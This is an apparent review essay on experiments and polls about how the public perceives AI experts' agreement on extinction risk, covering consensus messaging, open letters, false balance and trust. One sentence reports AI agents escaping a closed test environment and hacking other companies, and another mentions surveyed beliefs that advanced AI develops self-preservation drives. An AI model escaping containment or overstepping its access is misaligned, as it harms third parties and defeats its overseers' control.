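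*Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* describes an April 2023 study that used real expert statements. The researchers surveyed 300 Americans, in groups of 50, before and after showing them a news item. One was a CNN piece with Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must be paused, and another was a CNBC piece with Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, on the case for a six-month pause. Such items are closer to what people see in everyday life, but each had a different speaker, outlet and argument, and any of these might explain why viewers found one more persuasive than another. The groups were also very small. If half of a group of 50 supports a pause, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points in either direction.

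### Headlines about extinction

The largest experiments on AI risk varied the argument. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three of them, with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

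The researchers asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of The New York Times, so that the texts would differ only in content. One group of participants saw five headlines about existential threats, a second saw five about present harms, and a third saw five about AI's benefits. The control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

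The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the increase was 0.28 points among 3,000 Americans in February 2024 and 0.25 points among another 4,800 in June. In June, Hoes and Gilardi also asked for ratings from 1 to 10. The increase on that scale was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant once they corrected for the number of tests. The June increases were about 6% of the distance from 1 to 5 but only about 3% of the distance from 1 to 10. The headlines probably had some effect, but its measured size depends on the rating scale.

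There was no consistent sign that headlines about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms. In May 2024, participants who had seen these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction. In the larger June experiment, participants who had seen them rated it 0.11 points higher. Whichever headlines they had seen, participants thought that AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

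The experiments were large, and Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The experiments' main weakness as evidence about expert statements is that the five headlines about extinction differ from the five about bias in more than the danger they describe. News about extinction often quotes the experts who fear it, so readers may have been responding partly to the experts. Hoes and Gilardi also realised after the first experiment that their question about what AI was "capable of" could mix up likelihood and impact. They did not ask participants how many experts they thought were worried.

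### Fear and hope

Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* (existential risk), tested frightening and reassuring articles about AI on 1,200 Americans. Three groups each read a different article, and a fourth was the control. All three articles explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused them or if people lost control of them. One covered only the danger, another emphasised promising work to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

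The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. After reading it, 9% of people rated the existential risk "extremely high" on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to rate it "extremely low". The same article increased support for a six-month pause the most.

By contrast, readers of all three articles were more likely than the control group to support a federal agency to regulate AI, similar to the one that approves drugs. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance.

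Roniger's analysis gives a plausible reason why fear was not more persuasive here too. Readers found the frightening article less credible, and those who read the hopeful one were more likely to think that regulation would work. Someone who fears AI may still not support a new agency if she thinks it would be useless. But Roniger measured fear, credibility and confidence in regulation after people had read an article, rather than randomly assigning them, so her explanation depends on correlations, as the middle steps of the gateway belief model do.

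The study used only one article for each tone. A commenter on Roniger's post pointed out that something other than tone, such as a vivid example in one article, could have caused the differences. Roniger also warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and asked readers to interpret the results with caution. Her experiment is still useful because it shows that one message can affect perceived risk and support for a policy differently, so researchers who measure only one could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

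### Extinction compared with other themes

A more practical question for campaigners is whether to talk about extinction at all. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that they should not. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public to demand action on AI risks. In October 2025 the team tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

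Each respondent saw four of the messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Respondents repeated this 15 times with different sets of four, so each saw a typical message about three times. This method, known as maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas on a rating scale they might give every message a high score.

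Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most groups. Respondents aged 18 to 24 were an exception, ranking existential risk fourth of the six themes.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction is not an effective theme for engaging the public, but their test shows only that respondents found the other themes more motivating. That could be true even if every message would make people more likely to act. Respondents were also predicting what would move them to act, which people don't always do well. The test had no control group and didn't measure opinions before and after, so it can't show that messages about extinction fail to change minds. In the Zurich experiments, such messages changed minds slightly.

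Each theme also had only three messages. One unpopular message, in which a chatbot therapist makes a user doubt reality, lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been neutral. The three messages about existential risk might likewise have been poor examples of their kind.

The test came close to being a test of expert agreement, because the messages varied in tactic as well as theme. On jobs and children, plain statements of the danger did better than "appeals to consensus". But if each theme had at most one message of that type, it is impossible to tell whether respondents disliked the appeal to consensus or just the wording of that message.

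Trippenbach and colleagues also used Google searches to examine how the public reacted to real expert statements. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but were rare before and after. An international summit on AI safety that November had little effect. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported that a teenager had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. This suggests that the experts' statement did not lead many people to look for more information. Search data don't show what people believed, since someone could find the statement convincing without searching for it.

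### An evening with one expert

Most of these experiments used texts that take a few minutes to read. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on an audience that spent an hour with one speaker. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. After the talk, he spent about 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. He also answered questions from the audience.

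Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which makes the change look much larger than it was. Most people (54 of the 89) chose the same band both times, while 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one.

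The average change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

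Newcomers probably changed their minds more because they were hearing most of the arguments for the first time. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people. The familiarity ratings are also less reliable than they seem, because the organisers asked for them only after the event. Listeners who learned a lot that evening may have underrated how much they knew before.

The event had no control group, and in the 2019 climate experiment worry rose even among people who had not seen the message. Some of the Harvard audience may also have felt they ought to be more worried after listening to Soares, although they answered anonymously. The audience was not typical either, since 93% already agreed with the CAIS statement before the talk, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll. That left little room for the figure to rise, and it reached 96% afterwards.

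Soares and Kestin were both on stage and also wrote the paper. Their results are consistent with the idea that a long discussion can change the minds of interested newcomers. But the audience heard an expert, his arguments and the objections to them together, so the results can't show which of these changed anyone's mind.

### Why some people reject the CAIS statement

Researchers can also learn what might persuade people by asking those who are not persuaded. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a survey in which a new group of respondents read the statement, said whether they agreed with it and explained why. About 31% disagreed. The researchers sorted these respondents' explanations by theme, and some fell under more than one.

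| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common reason for rejecting the statement was partly a reaction to its wording. The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war to show how serious the danger is, and many respondents rejected the comparison. One wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad". Someone could hold that view and still want governments to act on AI, so some who rejected the statement may have been closer to its signatories than their answers suggest. Others mentioned climate change, which the statement omits. Younger respondents were more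 likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43% compared with 28%).

Many people who said AI was not yet a threat seemed to think this settled the matter, and did not explain why a future danger would need no preparation now. Some who trusted people to keep control believed that a computer can only do what its programmers tell it to. Rethink Priorities suggests that better arguments might change the minds of people with such mistaken beliefs, but it did not test this.

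None of the themes is about experts, so people apparently did not often say that most AI researchers disagree with the statement or that its signatories are untrustworthy. This could mean that a message about expert agreement would not address most sceptics' reasons. Someone who thinks climate change is more urgent, for example, could accept that many researchers fear extinction and still put climate change first. But people's failure to mention experts is weak evidence that beliefs about experts didn't influence them. The survey question was about the statement, not its signatories, and respondents who had never considered what experts believe were unlikely to mention it. People also don't always know why they hold an opinion. Somebody who writes that the risk of extinction from AI is "overblown" may think so because they believe no serious scientist worries about it.

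### Effects that no study has isolated

The studies have little in common, as a comparison of what they varied and measured shows.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Subject | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* | How many experts agree | AI that benefits society | Perceived agreement, beliefs, hope, support for research |
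| YouGov, second poll | Speakers and argument together | The pause letter | Support for a pause |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Speaker and argument, separately | AI and the environment | Beliefs, support for policies, buying preferences |
| *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* | Speaker, outlet and argument together | Pausing or controlling AI | Views on a pause |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Argument | Existential risk, present harms and benefits | AI's perceived capability, likelihood and impact |
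| Roniger | Tone of the argument | Existential risk | Perceived risk, support for regulation and a pause |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Argument and tactic | Six themes, including existential risk | Which message would prompt action |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Nothing (everyone heard the same talk) | Existential risk | Estimated probability, confidence, priority |

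The only study here that varied expert agreement was about AI's benefits, and the only one that varied the speaker separately from the argument was about energy. None of the studies of existential risk reports what participants thought experts believed. So if a warning about extinction made people more worried, it is unknown whether it did so by raising their estimate of how many experts shared the fear. When a commenter asked what to study next, Roniger listed the choice of communicator and channel among the open questions.

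The missing experiment could have everyone read the same paragraph about how people could lose control of AI. Half would be told that an AI researcher wrote it, and half that a journalist did. A random half of each group would also read what share of AI researchers give extinction or a similarly bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Everyone would then estimate how many researchers are worried, estimate the risk themselves and say which policies they support.

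To measure the effect of the figure, the researchers would compare everyone who read it with everyone who did not, regardless of the speaker. They could measure the effect of the speaker in the same way. With about 3,100 participants, each comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.1, the size of the climate message's effect on beliefs about human causes in the 27-country study. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 people for a single experiment. To find out whether any effect lasts, the researchers would have to question the same people again weeks later.

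## How people infer agreement from open letters, spokespeople and public disputes

Most people will never read a survey of AI researchers. They are more likely to see a headline about an open letter, an interview with a famous scientist, or two experts arguing on television, and they may judge the whole field by what they see. Psychologists have tested several of these cues on other subjects, including climate change, economics and film reviews. Researchers mostly have to infer whether the same cues shape what people think AI experts believe.

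### Signature counts

A long list of names can change how much agreement people think there is. In the climate experiments, people who saw the Oregon Petition, with its 31,487 signatures against the climate consensus, gave lower estimates of scientific agreement.

The number sounds large partly because readers don't learn how many people could have signed. If *S* people sign out of *N* who could have, and all of them accept the claim, then

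*S* ÷ *N* ≤ share of the group that accepts the claim ≤ 1

A signature count gives only the minimum share of a group that agrees with a statement, and readers can't calculate that share without knowing how many people could have signed. The Oregon Petition was open to Americans with a science degree, a group of more than 10 million. Even if every signature is genuine, the signers make up only about 0.3% of that group, or less, and the petition doesn't show how many of the others agree with them.

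The petition is also compatible with a 97% consensus, since 97% agreement among 1.05 million people would still leave about 31,500 who don't agree. And most people with science degrees are not climate scientists, the group that the 97% describes.

The same problem affects the best-known AI letter of 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the employees believe the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. One of their main concerns was that AI systems might start to design their own successors faster than anyone could understand or control.

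The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list that day and counted 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous.

| Employer | Signatories | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

These are shares of the list, not of each company's staff. Anthropic's 533 signatures would be 27% of a company with 2,000 employees but 11% of one with 5,000. For Google, it is unclear whom to count, since many of its employees don't work on AI. The list is also not a count of AI researchers, because the signatories include recruiters, salespeople and a content producer.

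| | Oregon Petition | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 31,487 | 1,134 on the day of publication |
| Who could sign | Americans with a science degree | Employees of leading AI companies |
| What the count can show | Some people with science degrees reject the climate consensus | Many AI company employees, including senior scientists, want tools for controlling the pace of AI development |
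| What the count can't show | What share of climate scientists reject it | What share of employees agree, or how likely they think extinction is |

The names on the AI list still show that some insiders worry about the speed of AI development. The signatories include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Even one such signature would disprove the claim that no senior researcher is concerned, however many researchers did not sign.

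The number of signatures can also change while opinions stay the same. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures on 2 August, about 17% more than on the first day. The number probably rose because more employees had heard of the statement. Organisers' choices also affect the count. The CAIS statement listed only names that met a certain standard, because its organisers thought this would give it more authority. A lower standard could have produced a longer list without persuading anyone new.

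Employees may find it easier to sign an open letter when their employer approves. In a statement quoted in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI said that the world would probably need to pace AI development at some point and that it hoped to help build the tools. OpenAI employees who signed were therefore not defying the company, and a signature that carries little risk is weaker evidence of strong conviction. But some employees who agreed with the letter may still have preferred not to put their names to a political request.

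### From signatures to "consensus"

Everyone on a list of signatories has endorsed the same text, so the list always looks unanimous. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that there was "such strong consensus" among staff of rival companies that people ought to pay attention. He is right that the rivalry matters, because a statement that competitors sign together is less likely to serve any one company's interests. But nearly half of the signatories on the first day worked for Anthropic, and the list contains no information about colleagues who disagreed.

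People who sign the same text may agree on little else. Struckman and Kupiec found that signatories of the pause letter who wanted to capture the public's attention had "wildly different perspectives" on which problems with AI were most pressing.

Headlines can then change what the signatories appear to want. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) both use the word "slowdown", but the signatories had not asked any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", although they were concerned about how the technology was advancing.

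A reader who saw only the headlines could reasonably but wrongly conclude that more than a thousand AI experts wanted an immediate slowdown. That conclusion would misstate what the signatories supported, who they were and possibly what share of experts agreed with them. The reader might then overestimate how many experts want a slowdown and still underestimate how many think AI safety deserves more attention.

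No experiment described here has tested how *Pacing the Frontier* affects perceived agreement. YouGov's 2023 experiment with the pause letter measured only support for a pause. The Oregon Petition results make it plausible that a large number of signatures would raise estimates of how many AI experts are worried, but the participants judged a different claim and saw a far larger number.

### Experts who disagree in public

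Journalists often quote one expert from each side of a dispute, which produces much the same article whether experts are split 50–50 or 95–5. Media researchers call the second case false balance, because the article gives readers the impression of an even split that doesn't exist.

*Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested whether this impression persists when people know how many experts hold each view. Koehler showed each of 393 Americans one of four statements about economics, with a table of how a panel of leading economists had responded to it.

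| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis raise prices at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why American wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

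Some participants saw only the table. Others also read two short comments, one from an economist who agreed with the statement and one from an economist who disagreed. The comments clearly reduced perceived agreement on the first two statements, where the economists largely agreed, but made little difference to the other two. On the first two, people who read the comments were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough to guide government policy. Both effects appeared even though the exact percentages were on the same screen.

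Koehler combined three measures of perceived agreement. For one, people estimated how many of another 20 economists would agree with the statement, which is the closest of the three to estimating the share of experts who accept a claim. That measure alone did not show a statistically significant effect. The comments may have changed people's general sense of conflict more than their numerical estimates.

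Koehler's three experiments with film reviews gave similar results. Participants saw how many critics had liked or disliked each of ten films, and some also read excerpts from the most positive and the most negative review. Those who read the excerpts distinguished less sharply between films that most critics praised and films that divided them. The effect ranged from *d* = 0.29 to *d* = 0.59 and was largest when he asked participants to rate each excerpt, which made them pay attention to it.

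In that last film experiment, he also asked how far the critics agreed in general. Higher numbers mean more perceived agreement.

| What participants read besides the table | Perceived agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.63 |
| The most positive and the most negative review | 2.53 |
| Two typical reviews | 4.48 |

Extreme reviews lowered perceived agreement and typical ones raised it, even though everyone saw the critics' overall verdicts and knew how Koehler had chosen the excerpts.

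Koehler acknowledges that earlier research on scientific topics had mixed results. In several studies, people who read balanced articles about the discredited link between vaccines and autism perceived more disagreement among experts. But in one study of news coverage, comments from a dissenting expert had no reliable effect. In another, conflicting articles made one of two scientific issues seem less uncertain.

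In newer research on climate change, false balance led audiences to doubt the scientific consensus (Northwestern University, 2022). According to a separate account from Northwestern, participants gave less weight to people who deny climate change after reading a statement about the broader expert consensus. Together with Koehler's results, this suggests that information about expert agreement can reduce the damage from false balance but not fully undo it.

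In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) varied how much scientific agreement 1,000 Americans read about. Even a small minority of dissenters made people doubt that an environmental problem existed and reduced their support for dealing with it. Support was highest among people who read nothing about the scientific debate.

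Aklin and Urpelainen infer that people assume very high consensus unless they hear otherwise. That is hard to reconcile with surveys in which people substantially underestimate the climate consensus. A simpler possibility is that people who read nothing about scientists did not think about them. Either way, the result suggests a problem for anyone publicising AI experts' views, because an accurate account would have to mention a lot of dissent.

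### What a televised argument about AI might do

Applying these results to AI is an inference, because Koehler's participants judged films and economics, and did so from written comments. He suggests that a video of two experts debating might distort perceptions more, but he did not test this.

Suppose a television programme invites Yoshua Bengio, who signed the CAIS statement, and Yann LeCun, who in 2023 considered the risk effectively zero. A viewer who knows nothing else may conclude that AI researchers are evenly split and guess 50% when a pollster asks how many are worried. That guess would be fairly accurate if "worried" means giving extinction or a similarly bad outcome at least a 10% chance, as 38% to 51% of researchers did in the 2023 survey. But an even split would be the wrong impression of whether researchers think society should give AI safety research higher priority, since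 70% agreed that it should.

The comments in Koehler's study also distorted perceptions mainly where experts largely agreed. By analogy, a televised argument should do little to distort the public's view of whether researchers put the risk above 10%, because researchers are divided on that. It could do more harm if viewers concluded that researchers are equally divided about whether the danger deserves any attention.

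The programme would probably also exaggerate how far apart researchers are. Producers have good reason to invite people with strong opposing views, because they make more exciting television, but the median researcher in 2023 put the risk at 5%. Two guests who both said 5% would represent the middle of the field better and, judging by the film experiments, make the field look more united.

### Prominent voices

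A single well-known person can shape public opinion without an open letter or a public dispute. In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, Neri and Cozman (2020) studied Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 to find out when people began to associate AI with danger. They used the social amplification of risk framework, a theory of how people and the media strengthen or weaken signals about a danger as they pass them on.

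Neri and Cozman found that posts about AI risk mostly concerned existential risk, which became a popular subject after the last quarter of 2014. They attribute its popularity to public statements by experts, since there had been no AI disaster to explain it. One news report they cite, from December 2014, covers Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end mankind. Hawking was a physicist, not an AI researcher, but many readers probably counted him as an expert.

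This is reasonable evidence that famous people put extinction on the public agenda, but weak evidence about perceived agreement, because someone can share Hawking's warning without any idea of how many AI researchers agree with him. Twitter users are also not typical of the public, and a rise in posts after a statement doesn't prove that the statement caused it. The contrast between experts and disasters has also become less clear since 2018. Axios reports that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies.

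People may generalise from one person even when they know the person is unusual. Koehler describes a 1980 experiment in which participants watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard. Participants who knew the guard was unusually cruel still let him influence their view of prison guards in general. Viewers who see one frightened AI researcher may generalise in the same way, particularly if nobody tells them how typical the researcher is.

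The warnings of 2026 may also look more independent of each other than they were. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger were among the 533 Anthropic employees who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the end of its first day. In September, Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate of the chance of human extinction made news separately, as did an essay by Amodei, another signatory. A reader who followed this news could easily count the same three people twice. Papers with many authors can lead to the same double counting, since some of the authors may already have signed several letters.

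According to Landymore, Coxon also said that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", so his audience didn't have to infer his colleagues' agreement from his resignation. But he gave no probability, and "could" covers anything from a tiny chance to near certainty.

### Whether famous voices misrepresent the field

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London argue that "a few powerful voices" dominate the public debate and draw attention to extreme promises and threats. The researchers they surveyed had much more varied concerns. Hype, meaning exaggerated claims about AI, was the greatest worry in 5.1% of answers, and public misunderstanding of AI in 5.4%, both larger shares than existential risk received.

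Famous voices may mislead the public about AI's promise as well as its danger. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 76% thought that scaling up the AI methods of the time was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Someone who had heard only from companies scaling up those methods would probably have guessed a much lower figure. The survey is older than the AI systems of 2026, so researchers may have changed their minds since.

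The AI Impacts results show that researchers can worry about extinction without it being their greatest worry, which weakens the argument about existential risk. The famous people who warn about extinction may therefore give the wrong impression of researchers' priorities but a fair impression of how many take the risk seriously.

To show that these voices mislead the public, researchers would also have to measure what people conclude from them. O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers' opinions with the public's own opinions, not with what people think researchers believe. Their claim about who dominates the debate could be right even if most of the audience realises that a few executives can't speak for the whole field.

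### Trust in AI scientists and company leaders

Credibility appears to account for part of the effect of climate consensus messages, and people see AI scientists as less credible than climate scientists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys compared the two groups on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* attributes the more negative view of AI scientists mainly to doubts about their prudence.

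The researchers considered whether people were wary of AI scientists because the field was so new. That doesn't seem to be the reason, since opinions didn't significantly improve from 2024 to 2025, when AI was becoming more common in daily life. Perceptions of AI were less politically divided than perceptions of climate science, which may have made it easier to inform both parties about AI experts' views. But these surveys took place before the political arguments of 2026.

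The Quinnipiac University Poll found in September 2026 that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in AI company leaders, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot of trust. The pollsters asked about company leaders, so the result doesn't show how Americans view academic researchers or employees who criticise their own companies.

Whether distrust affects perceived agreement could depend on the reason for it. People who consider an executive a poor judge of risk may still accept that he is frightened and count him among the worried experts, but they have no reason to count him if they think he is advertising his product. In the Politico poll of September 2026, 26% of respondents thought that AI leaders were warning about existential risk as a marketing stunt, according to Landymore. These respondents could hear many executives warn about extinction without raising their estimate of how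 many experts believe in the danger.

Landymore calls the sceptics "a loud minority", but some of the other 74% may have had no opinion rather than believing that the leaders were sincere. The two polls can also both be right, because someone who believes AI leaders' warnings may distrust them for continuing to build the technology. A resignation is harder to dismiss as marketing than a chief executive's speech, because the person gives up a job. An experiment could also test whether the public makes this distinction.

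### Whether the warnings of September 2026 changed perceived agreement

The warnings reached a huge audience and may well have led people to think more AI experts are worried, but polls of the public's own fears can't confirm this. In that autumn's Quinnipiac University Poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. People may have raised their estimate of expert concern without changing their view of everyday AI, or the warnings may have had little effect on either.

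To find out whether the warnings changed people's impressions, pollsters would need to ask the same question, about the same claim and group of experts, before and after the warnings. Asking people in October whether their impression had changed would be a poor substitute, because they may not remember what they thought in August. Two separate samples of 1,000 people each would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about four points in the average guess, if individual guesses have a standard deviation of 30 points. Interviewing the same people twice would usually detect smaller changes, but the first interview might make them pay more attention to the news.

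A pollster who was asking such a question in the week Coxon resigned could also compare people who answered just before the news with people who answered just after. The two groups would have to be similar in other respects, since people who respond quickly to a survey may differ from those who need reminders. This comparison would isolate the effect of the resignation better than comparing spring with autumn, because OpenAI's security incident and *Pacing the Frontier* also came between those two polls.

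It would help if pollsters asked separately about AI company staff and university researchers. Most of the warnings came from companies, so people might have raised their estimates of agreement among company staff but not among academics. Pollsters could also ask how many climate scientists accept human-caused warming. If estimates of agreement rose by the same amount on both subjects, the warnings about AI would probably not be the reason.

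These surveys would show whether perceived agreement rose, but not whether the consensus gap narrowed. Measuring the gap would require surveying AI researchers again at about the same time, because the events that alarmed the public may have changed the experts' minds too.

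## Whether to tell the public that experts agree

Climate campaigners publicise the 97% figure because they expect it to correct a mistake and win support for action. The argument for publicising AI researchers' views on extinction in the same way has five premises:

1. AI experts largely agree on a claim that matters for extinction risk.
2. The public underestimates how far they agree.
3. A consensus message corrects this error.
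4. People who correct the error become more concerned.
5. Raising concern in this way is honest and useful.

A campaigner who wants new laws needs all five premises to be true. Someone who only wants the public to be well informed doesn't need concern to rise, and could accept a fall.

### Agreement on a measured cause and agreement on a forecast

Climate scientists are explaining warming they have already measured. No measurement can show whether the chance of extinction from AI is closer to 1% or 50%, so a figure of 5% would still be a guess even if every researcher agreed on it.

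Experts' guesses about the risk differ enormously. Answers to the general question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey ran from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). In the December 2024 survey, the median answer was 10%, a quarter of answers were 1% or lower, and a quarter were 25% or higher. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania argues from these figures that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but that here "the field can't agree on anything".

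Researchers also disagree about the reasoning behind their estimates. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. These beliefs tended to cluster, with some respondents seeing future AI as a tool that people control and others seeing it as an agent that people might not control. An average of the two groups' estimates may describe a view that few people in either group hold.

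Some people doubt that AI researchers are experts on extinction risk. Landrum and Slater argue in *Open Questions in Scientific Consensus Messaging Research* that agreement among scientists is a useful guide to the truth when their community has norms such as organised scepticism, competition and peer review. Machine-learning researchers test each other's claims about how to train a model, but they have no comparable way to test forecasts of extinction. Asking them for such forecasts is a little like asking aircraft engineers how likely an air war is, because the answer also depends on governments and armies.

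Defenders of consensus messages can reply that researchers need only agree that the danger deserves priority, not how probable it is. In December 2024, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more AI safety research, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) accepts that nobody can find an objective probability, but argues that the risks deserve serious attention because knowledgeable people, including some who built the systems, consider them substantial. Geoffrey Hinton took a similar position in a BBC interview, as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He said that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, but that 10% did not seem unreasonable.

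One of Hanania's readers argued that governments should respond to a 2% chance of extinction in much the same way as to a 17% chance, by trying to make it many times smaller. Researchers who disagree about the number could therefore still agree about what to do. About three-quarters of the answers in December 2024 were 1% or higher, and many people would want precautions against a 1% chance of extinction.

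This is a good reply, but it supports only a modest message, because researchers don't agree that AI development should slow down. When AI Impacts asked them what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% chose slower and 29% chose the current pace. Setting priorities also means weighing AI against other problems, and AI researchers have no special authority on that.

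A campaigner might instead point to agreement on a similar claim. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and see their peers' reasoning in between. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. But $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, and that is far short of extinction. The experts also had different priorities. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common concern, but only 26.8% of the experts ranked them in their top three, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

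### An error that nobody has measured

Without a direct poll of how much people think experts agree, the claim that the public underestimates expert concern is a guess. Some people may now overestimate it. Someone who read the warnings from Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger in the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) could easily conclude that nearly all AI researchers see a serious risk. If she then learned that 51% of those surveyed gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance, she would lower her estimate of how many researchers see a serious risk.

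Portfolio seems to be written for readers who make the opposite mistake, since it presents the same survey as evidence that the fear extends well beyond a few loud insiders. Both kinds of reader probably exist. Campaigners could poll one or two thousand people before writing a message to find out which mistake is more common. An accurate figure for expert opinion would help both groups.

People can also get a figure without any campaign, by asking a chatbot. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The 10% in its title matches researchers' median answer from December 2024. A user might think the chatbot's answer is independent of the researchers' answers, although the models were probably trained on articles about the same surveys.

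### Which numbers change people's minds about experts

The climate experiments give strong evidence that a short message can change how much people think scientists agree, but the wording matters. Landrum and Slater point out that when Myers and colleagues told people that "an overwhelming majority" of climate scientists agreed, without giving a number, their estimates of agreement were no higher than those of people who saw no message. Both groups may have thought of a majority as about 60%.

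The size of the percentage matters too. In a 2018 experiment by Chinn, Lane and Hart, which Landrum and Slater describe, people read about topics with no political or religious charge. Those told that 25% or 45% of scientists agreed thought the science was less certain than people told nothing about agreement. Those told 65%, 85% or 95% did not differ significantly from people told nothing. The 51% of AI researchers who gave at least a 10% chance falls between 45% and 65%, so a message with this figure might make the danger seem more doubtful.

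Readers may also not believe the message. In an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov, 65% of the people who saw a climate consensus message doubted that it accurately represented the views of all scientists. Readers would have better reasons to doubt a message about AI. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in December 2024 replied. AI Impacts also thinks staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

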